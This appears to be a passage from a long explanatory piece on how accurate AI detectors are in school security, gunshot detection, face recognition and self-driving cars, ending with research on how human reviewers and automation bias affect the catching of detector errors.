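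Full coverage might not have helped much at Antioch. Cameras can't see a gun in a bag or under a coat, so the detector can warn people only after someone takes the weapon out. Undark repeats a claim that going from capturing an image to dispatching officers takes less than five seconds. Even if that is true, officers then have to get there, and the shooting lasted 17 seconds. A review like Kenwood's would have ended after the last shot. A camera detector could do more when someone walks across a car park with a rifle, or after the first shots, when police need to know where the gunman is.

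Independent tests of these products are scarce. One school district in California tried Omnilert on its own cameras in August 2022, with armed officers walking in view. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* (2022) reports that one car park camera produced no detections, although an officer drew a gun and held it up well within the advertised range. An officer with a rifle walked around for a long time at a second camera, which produced two detections, both after the light improved. Cameras at the district office did better, with three detections at the entrance and seven in the lobby, but these were still fewer than the testers expected.

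The test was small, and the software is now four years older. The test also counted detections rather than incidents. If the software detects an armed intruder early, missing him in the next 50 frames does little harm. But the test showed that the same software did much worse on some of the district's cameras than on others, which buyers need to know. Other districts could repeat the test in a morning.

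Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. The Maryland Center for School Safety concluded that no definitive research shows that weapon detection systems of any type reduce incidents.

### Scanners at the door

A walk-through scanner is an advanced metal detector, so it can find hidden weapons. It analyses the signal to distinguish weapons from phones and water bottles. The AI versions add cameras and mark the suspicious spot on a screen with a red box. A staff member then searches the bag or the person.

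Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses scanners made by Evolv in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that school officials gave the city council. The scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% trigger an alert, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

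That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school, and about 756,000 searches over a 180-day school year. If no student carried a weapon, the scanners' specificity was about 70%, far below that of any detector in the medical trials. If each search takes 15 seconds, a school spends 39 minutes of staff time on them every morning, which several people can share. This is workable because the response to an alert is so mild, but staff probably don't search the 150th laptop bag of the morning as carefully as the first.

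The city schools' chief of staff said that the system "seems to be serving as a deterrent", since it isn't finding many weapons. That could be true, because a student who knows about the scanner may well leave a knife at home. But the same record would result if students hadn't been bringing weapons before, or if the scanners had missed the ones they brought, as a machine that alerted only on laptops would.

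Practical tests could distinguish between these explanations. Staff could hand-search a random sample of the students who pass without an alert to estimate how many weapons the scanners miss. Testers could carry replica weapons through the scanners on ordinary mornings. To measure deterrence, researchers could count the weapons found inside schools by other means, such as tips and locker searches, before and after the scanners arrive, and compare the change with that at similar schools without scanners.

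The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Seven Maryland districts told the state's researchers that weapon detection had increased school safety, with comments about a "huge deterrent effect" and "significant reductions in weapons", but these are the views of people who chose to buy the systems. The researchers' study also cites national research on metal detectors, which found some reports of fewer students bringing weapons but no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation. A scanner could keep knives out and still have no effect on most school violence, because most of it doesn't involve a weapon.

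Evolv's scanners find some weapons and miss others. Undark reports that police arrested one student after a scanner led to a loaded gun in his backpack. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and, according to the police, later stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused the company of deceptive advertising. Utica replaced the scanners at the high school with traditional metal detectors.

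Other Maryland districts seem to have reached a similar view. Walk-through detectors cost an average of $17,500 each without AI and about $100,000 with it. Six districts were considering the cheaper kind and none the AI kind. Staffing is an even bigger obstacle, since each lane needs at least two people. The AI detectors are meant to save labour by ignoring harmless objects, but in Baltimore they still flag three students in ten.

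Scanners make errors partly because they have to detect a small knife among the keys, laptops and metal bottles that students carry. Making a scanner more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Airports make detection easier by having passengers empty their pockets and take out their laptops. Schools buy these scanners largely so that students don't have to do that, and they get more false alarms or misses as a result.

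### The Wi-Fi detector

CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to avoid queues and cameras. Its system, Wi-AI, uses small sensors near an entrance to measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals. Metal reflects radio waves strongly and the human body absorbs them, so a gun under a coat should alter the signal. Software looks for patterns it associates with weapons and alerts staff by text or email.

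In a press release about one school district's order, CurvePoint said its system detects hidden and visible threats and automatically alerts administrators. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania began installing the system in December 2025 and planned to start using it in September 2026. By November the school had turned it off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday items for guns* (2026) reports that the system mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said it was "not near 95%".

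CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment, and he blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* also describes a delay rather than an end. The explanation is plausible, but the product is meant to work at crowded entrances. Wi-Fi signals bounce off walls, lockers and everybody in the room, so a crowd of arriving students changes the signal far more than one water bottle does. A system trained at one entrance could also fail at another with a different shape, which would be an extreme case of distribution shift.

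If the 95% target meant that 5% of harmless entries would trigger an alert, a school with 2,000 students would get about 100 false alarms every morning. A 5% rate is a sixth of what Baltimore City accepts from Evolv. A school could handle that many alarms by having staff search bags at the door, but Wi-AI was meant to make those staff unnecessary.

Hempfield's trial worked fairly well as a test. The school kept its existing walk-through detector throughout, found the problem before relying on the new system, and will get its money back. Few of the other buyers described here ran a trial that could have led them to switch the product off.

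### Listening for gunshots

Gunshot detectors report that someone has already fired a gun, and are meant to bring police and ambulances sooner. Indoor versions, which one Maryland district uses, combine a microphone with an infrared sensor that picks up the muzzle flash. City-wide versions rely on sound alone. The best known is ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking.

Microphones on rooftops and lamp posts record the time at which a loud bang reaches them. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so a microphone 343 metres further from the gun hears it a second later. If the gun is at position $x$, the microphones are at $m_1$ and $m_2$, the sound arrives at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $v$ is the speed of sound, then

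$$|x-m_1|-|x-m_2|=v\,(t_1-t_2)$$

Each pair of microphones narrows the possible positions to a curve, and the estimated location is where several curves cross. Software then classifies the sound, and a human reviewer listens to the recording before the company alerts the police. Locating a bang is well understood, but telling a gunshot from a firework or a backfiring car is much harder, especially among echoing buildings.

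Officers responding to ShotSpotter alerts often find no evidence of a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* concluded that police responses to the alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun-related crime. The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 audit reached a similar result. Of the 940 alerts that the city's police responded to in June 2023, they confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and decided 47 were unfounded. They couldn't tell whether the other 771 were shootings. In the months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

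SoundThinking has advertised 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate. It calculates such figures by counting an alert as correct unless a police customer reports a mistake. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, and has little reason to file a report. The company fairly objects that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. People who fire into the air and drive off may leave no victim or witness, and their casings may be impossible to find in the dark.

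The 771 unconfirmed alerts could be mostly gunshots or mostly fireworks, so neither the 13% nor the 97% estimates the positive predictive value. The true value lies between 13% and 95%. The upper limit assumes that gunshots caused all 893 of the 940 alerts that were not shown to be unfounded. To narrow that range, a city could take a random sample of alerts and look for independent evidence, such as sound from nearby doorbell cameras. It could also fire live rounds at known times and places to measure how many shots the detector misses.

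To an officer, the cause of an empty street hardly matters, because the trip takes the same time either way. It matters more whether the faster alerts do any good. Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large American counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect of ShotSpotter on gun homicides or arrests. The microphones usually cover only a few neighbourhoods, so county figures could miss a local effect. But when Piza and colleagues studied the covered areas in Kansas City, they found that police collected more ballistic evidence and that shootings didn't fall.

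The system may also slow down other police work. Topper and Ferrazares studied its introduction in Chicago, where different districts received it at different times, and found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to emergency calls. They attribute the delay to officers being busy with ShotSpotter alerts. An early alert could still save a wounded person whom nobody has called about. A study of overall crime would not detect a handful of such cases, so a city that buys the system for this purpose should count how many people it saves.

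### Face recognition in tests

Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. Police use the software live on passers-by or for retrospective searches. In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software looks for the most similar faces in a database of custody, driving licence or web photographs.

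The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuous tests of face recognition algorithms, which any developer can enter. With good-quality custody photographs, the best algorithms now miss the right person in well under 1% of searches, even in databases of millions. People can't come close to this, because nobody could look through ten million faces and most of us are bad at matching photographs of strangers.

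The averages conceal large differences between groups. In 2019, NIST's Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When they compared pairs of photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, with the highest rates among people from East Asia and West and East Africa. Several algorithms from China did not have the high false-match rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is an important cause. Misses differed much less between groups. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches, so the gap isn't inevitable.

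It was still present in software that British police were using in 2025. When the National Physical Laboratory tested that software at the setting police used, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The overall rate reported earlier, about 27 per 1,000 (2.7%), was far above the rate for white people and well below the rates for Asian and Black people.

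Live face recognition has a better record in Britain. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the ten were for Black people, a worrying proportion, but ten cases are too few to measure a rate. A false alert can do harm even without an arrest. In February 2024, officers in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, and held him for around 20 minutes while he tried to prove that he wasn't the man on their list.

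### How accurate software leads to wrongful arrests

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. WDAY News reported that police had used face recognition on surveillance images of the suspect, and that a detective then decided Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs looked like the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve.

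NIST's test results are compatible with cases like this one. The headline result in a test is how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but an investigator doesn't know whether the culprit is in there. If the culprit isn't, every match is wrong, however accurate the software is. The table applies the National Physical Laboratory's figures for the 0.80 threshold (10 misses and 27 false matches per 1,000 searches) to three hypothetical police forces that each run 1,000 searches.

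| Culprits who are in the database | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 891 | about 3 | 99.7% |
| 500 | 495 | about 14 | 97% |
| 50 | about 50 | about 26 | 66% |

The same software is almost always right for the first force and wrong a third of the time for the last. The laboratory's test had a threshold, whereas some American investigators receive a list of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. A search for someone who isn't in the database then always returns innocent people.

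A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him. If two strangers' photographs match with probability $f$, a search of a database of $N$ people will return about $Nf$ strangers. With a false match rate of one in a million and ten million licence photographs, the search will return about ten. Surveillance images make this worse because a blurred face seen from above resembles many more people than a good custody photograph does.

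After a face search, the next step in an investigation often adds less evidence than it seems to. The software picks a face out of millions because it resembles the suspect's, so a detective who compares the two photographs, as the detective in Fargo did, will see a resemblance whether or not the match is right. The same is true of a witness who picks the person out of a photographic line-up. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after a search matched his old driving licence photograph to a poor surveillance image. A security contractor had picked him out of a line-up, but she had seen the theft only on video.

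Useful confirmation of a match has to come from evidence that the search didn't select for, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a bank record. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States based on face recognition matches, and reported that routine checks, such as looking into alibis, could have cleared most of those arrested. Eight is certainly an undercount, because a case becomes known only if the person can prove that the match was wrong and somebody publicises it. Nobody has a good count of the searches or the correct arrests either, so nobody can calculate how often face recognition arrests are mistaken.

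This also helps explain why London's false alerts did not lead to arrests. An officer who gets a live alert meets the person within seconds, and can ask for a name and look at the face from any angle before deciding what to do. After a retrospective search, the first meeting may be the arrest itself, months later and hundreds of miles away. Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit addresses this problem by barring the city's police from arresting anyone based on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

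## Should a car see the road as a driver does?

A self-driving car has to detect people, vehicles and signs in a fraction of a second, at speed and sometimes in bad weather, so it can't wait for a human reviewer before it brakes for a pedestrian. Two American companies have chosen different sensors. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras, and a person behind the wheel must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar.

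### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, arguing that people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution to self-driving. The argument suits roads fairly well because engineers designed them for eyes. Traffic lights and brake lights convey information by colour, which neither lidar nor radar detects. Waymo's cars need cameras too, so the dispute is about whether cameras are enough.

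Human drivers prove that vision is enough to drive about as well as a human, given a human brain, but not that it is enough for current neural networks or that other sensors wouldn't help. People also crash in fog and low sun, so matching them is a modest goal. Nor does it follow that vision is the "only way", since one working solution doesn't rule out others. The reasoning is similar to that of the inventors, discussed by Hayes and Ford, who thought that flight required flapping wings.

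Musk's other argument is better. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and he said its vision software had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. Whether that is plausible depends on what each sensor measures and how software combines the measurements.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail, but it doesn't measure distance. Software has to infer that from cues such as an object's apparent size, or from the shift in its position between two cameras. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object at distance $Z$ shifts by

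$$\text{shift}=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

If two cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 60 metres away shifts by five pixels between their images. An error of one pixel in measuring that shift would put the car at 50 or 75 metres.

Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels at speed $c$, so an echo that returns after time $t$ comes from a distance of

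$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

A lidar pulse takes 0.4 millionths of a second to reach an object 60 metres away and return, and a timing error of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by only 15 centimetres, however far away the object is. But most lidars don't measure speed directly, so software has to work it out by comparing an object's position in successive scans.

Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also measures speed from a single echo, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the waves it reflects. For a radar of frequency $f_0$ and an object approaching at speed $v$, the change is

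$$\Delta f=\frac{2vf_0}{c}$$

At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, an approach speed of 10 metres per second raises the frequency of the echo by about 5,100 hertz. Only movement towards or away from the car shifts the frequency, so a pedestrian who crosses the road at a right angle hardly changes it.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | Works normally | Works normally |
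| Glare | Bright light can hide objects | Direct sun adds some noise | Works normally |
| Fog and dust | Loses contrast and range | Scattered light shortens the range and causes false echoes | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops blur the lens, wet roads reflect lights | Weaker echoes, some false ones | Slightly shorter range, more so in heavy rain |
| Main weakness | Distance | Colour | Fine detail |

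Jalopnik's claim that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar is about right for radar but overstated for lidar, which uses light and can fail in thick fog for much the same reason as a camera. Radar, however, is so poor at fine detail that a stopped lorry can be hard to distinguish from a metal sign above the road.

### When the sensors disagree

Sensor fusion is the combination of several sensors' measurements into one estimate. If two sensors measure the same distance as $d_1$ and $d_2$, with typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a standard method gives more weight to the more precise one:

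$$\hat d=\frac{d_1/\sigma_1^2+d_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose a camera estimates that a car is 60 metres away, with a typical error of 6 metres, and radar estimates 50 metres, with a typical error of 2. The combined estimate is 51 metres, with a typical error of 1.9.

Averaging doesn't help if radar detects an object and the camera software detects nothing. The radar might be picking up another car hidden by fog or an echo from a bridge. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will miss fewer real ones but brake more often for nothing, and the driver behind may hit it. Waiting for both to agree has the opposite effect. A better rule is to trust the camera on a clear day and the radar in fog.

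In theory, an extra sensor can't make the best possible decision worse, because the software could always ignore it. So Musk's complaint about radar is really about how hard it is to combine radar with cameras well. The car has to detect when its cameras have become unreliable, but the multimodal models tested in murky water and fog often kept reporting high confidence after their accuracy had collapsed. Developers can instead feed raw data from all the sensors into one network and let it learn how much weight to give each. But it can only learn this from the weather in its training data, so a dust storm could be a severe distribution shift.

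Sensor fusion is attractive mainly because different types of sensor fail for different physical reasons. Low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, so the errors of a camera and a radar should overlap much less than those of two cameras pointing the same way.

### Separate stages or a single network

A modular system processes the car's measurements in stages. A detector finds and classifies objects. A tracker links each object to its earlier positions and estimates its speed. A predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed.

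Engineers can test each stage separately. They can count the pedestrians that the detector misses at 50 metres, check whether the tracker follows a cyclist who passes behind a van, and compare predicted paths with actual ones three seconds later. They can also give the planner an accurate scene in a simulator and see whether it still plans badly. The weakness of this design is that each stage gets only what the previous one passes on. If the detector outputs only "pedestrian" and a position, the planner can't account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

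An end-to-end model uses one network to turn sensor data into steering and braking, or into a planned path. Developers usually train it largely on recordings of human drivers, so it can pick up cues that nobody thought to list as a category. Tesla moved Full Self-Driving (FSD) to this design in 2024. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that the next version will have a much bigger network and will couple prediction and control more tightly.

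Engineers can test what an end-to-end car does, in simulation or on the road, but it's harder to find out which part of the network caused a mistake. Many of these models can also output a map of the objects around the car, which engineers can check for errors. But a correct map doesn't prove that the network used it to decide when to brake. Imitating drivers can also teach a network shortcuts. In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described how a network can learn to brake when the brake indicator is lit if the dashboard is visible in the training video, because the two always occur together in the recordings.

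The choice of sensors is separate from the choice between an end-to-end model and a modular system. A developer could connect lidar to an end-to-end model, or build a modular system that uses only cameras, as Dickmanns did on the autobahn.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and a modular system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed reconstruction in 2019 from the car's own records:

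| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
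| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 100 metres away, and she kept walking across the road. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her sideways movement, so it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing.

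At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds it calculated that steering would no longer work, but it still didn't brake. Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had added a one-second delay in which the system checked the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at about 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the report, braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) at 1.2 seconds would have cut that to under 20, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

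The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A narrow system that only had to brake for obstacles would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

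Better sensors wouldn't have fixed this. An engineer could have found the fault by giving the tracker a steadily moving object, changing its label every half-second and checking the estimated speed. The modular design also helped the investigators, because each stage had recorded its output. They would have had much more trouble explaining why the car didn't brake if it had used an end-to-end model that kept no such records.

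### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate, based on police records, of the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It adjusts this estimate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways. By this measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

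| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The improvement is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports, mostly about Waymo, from several driverless fleets. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times for every time it hit someone else. Among human drivers, hitting and being hit are equally common by definition.

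Much of this evidence comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The reduction was still 90% compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, so Waymo's advantage isn't only because its cars are new.

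Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have since done their own analysis. According to Jang, they found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police. The reduction is smaller than Waymo's, but it covers a different and generally milder set of crashes.

The injury figures probably make driverless cars look safer than they are, for two reasons. First, Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. Second, in about half of the driverless crashes that Jang studied, the car had no one inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. The airbag figure is more reliable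 because it isn't adjusted for unreported crashes and doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt.

The serious-injury result rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Deaths are too rare to compare, since human drivers would have had only about three over this distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so these figures don't apply to unmapped rural roads.

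### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla built a special-purpose detector for failures in the car's other detectors. What it calls a degradation detection system is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency also found other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference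 in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made such crashes hard to identify.

The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for the visibility detector's thresholds, its counts of misses and false alarms, and how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It asks why a 2024 update changed the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and asks whether Tesla stands by its public claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting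 police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way in October.

Radar works in glare and dust, so it would probably have detected at least some of the vehicles that FSD missed. But NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes alone. To compare FSD with human drivers in low sun, it would need to know how far each had driven in those conditions.

Teslarati reports Tesla's own figures, which cover all conditions: cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off an airbag, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average American car. The fairer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking, which travelled about 2.1 million miles between such crashes. This reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to about 2.5-fold. Even the smaller advantage reflects FSD and an attentive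 driver together, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they take over for difficult junctions, manual driving will look more dangerous than it is.

### Failures that lidar doesn't prevent

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo taxi in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times that school year, including some times after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled just over 3,000 vehicles to correct their software.

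Lidar can measure the distance to a school bus to within a few centimetres, but to stop when required, the car needs a camera to detect the bus's lights and a planner that applies the rule correctly. For the same reason, lidar could do little about the problems in another NHTSA investigation of Tesla, which concerns how FSD responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

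A car with lidar can still hit a solid object directly in front of it. In May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a telephone pole in an alley in Phoenix. The lidar had almost certainly detected the pole, but the software didn't treat it as something the car had to avoid. According to the recall notice, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm a collision with an object would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway.

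### Why crash records can't settle the argument about sensors

Waymo's published record is much stronger than Tesla's, but it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to lidar, because the two companies differ in nearly everything else. Waymo maps its streets in advance, maintains its own fleet and has remote staff who can advise a stuck car. Tesla sells cars that people take almost anywhere, including on motorways and on roads that nobody has mapped for self-driving. A Tesla driver can prevent a crash that FSD would have caused, or fail to prevent it because they have stopped paying attention. The companies' software also differs, and a good planner can compensate for a mediocre sensor by slowing down.

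Public records aren't detailed enough to separate these effects. Federal filings list Tesla's systems as engaged in three more fatal crashes, but redactions limit what the public can learn (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). In other cases nobody outside the company knows whether the system was on. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD running, but they hadn't confirmed that FSD was on.

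A company that uses all three sensors could measure what the other two add to cameras without putting anyone at risk. It could train one version of its software on recordings from all the sensors and another on camera recordings alone, then test both on the same recorded drives. Its engineers would compare how early each version detected pedestrians in darkness, fog and glare, and how often it would have braked unnecessarily. The result would apply only to that company's cameras and software, but differences in maps, drivers and routes would not affect the comparison.

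### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

In research published in January 2025, the IIHS avoided some of these problems by testing every car with the same pedestrian dummy. It drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The testers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, some of which had reflective material. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run.

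The Honda and the Mazda did worse when the pedestrian wore reflective strips, and in many runs the cars didn't slow down at all. Strips on the limbs and joints help human drivers because they move in a pattern that people recognise at once as someone walking. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a few moving points of light are enough for this. David Kidd, who led the IIHS research, thought the moving strips had probably confused the cars' sensors. A network trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognise a set of bright bands as a person.

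The Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with radar. The Subaru uses a pair of cameras and no forward radar, so in this test the car with the more human-like sensors did best. The test can't show that two cameras beat a camera and radar, because it covered only three models and their software also differs. But the results show that adding a sensor doesn't guarantee better detection. The failure matters most for road workers and emergency crews, who wear reflective clothing because they work close to traffic at night.

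## Do human reviewers catch the detector's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a detector's mistakes, but seeing the detector's answer can make them worse at catching them, especially when the detector has missed something. What they can catch also depends on what they are shown. A school safety officer who sees only alerts can cancel a false alarm but can't notice a gun the detector missed. A radiologist who reads every mammogram can catch both kinds of error. Even when reviewers catch an error, it achieves little if other people ignore the result, as at Kenwood, where the police came even though the reviewers were right.

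### People overlook rare targets

People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had untrained volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that drivers become less likely to notice road hazards as hazards become rarer.

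Someone who reviews alerts can face this problem too. The base rate among alerts is the detector's positive predictive value, which can be tiny even after the detector has removed nearly all the harmless cases. The hypothetical gun detector described earlier raised 80 correct alerts and about 15,000 false ones, so its reviewer would see roughly one gun in every 190 alerts. If she missed 7% of those guns, the system would catch 74 of the original 100. If she missed 30%, it would catch 56. The real loss may be smaller, because the detector shows her where to look, while Wolfe's volunteers had to search the whole image.

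Part of the explanation is that people have thresholds too, and they demand more evidence before saying "yes" when "no" is nearly always the right answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some tasks people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. Attention is another part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds drifted from the task. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks may help reviewers more than reminders to be less strict.

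Older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watch for long periods, also suggests that people are more likely to miss events when they are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A gun reviewer can replay a clip if she has time, so her task is closer to the radiologist's.

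### When the machine gives the wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

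| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

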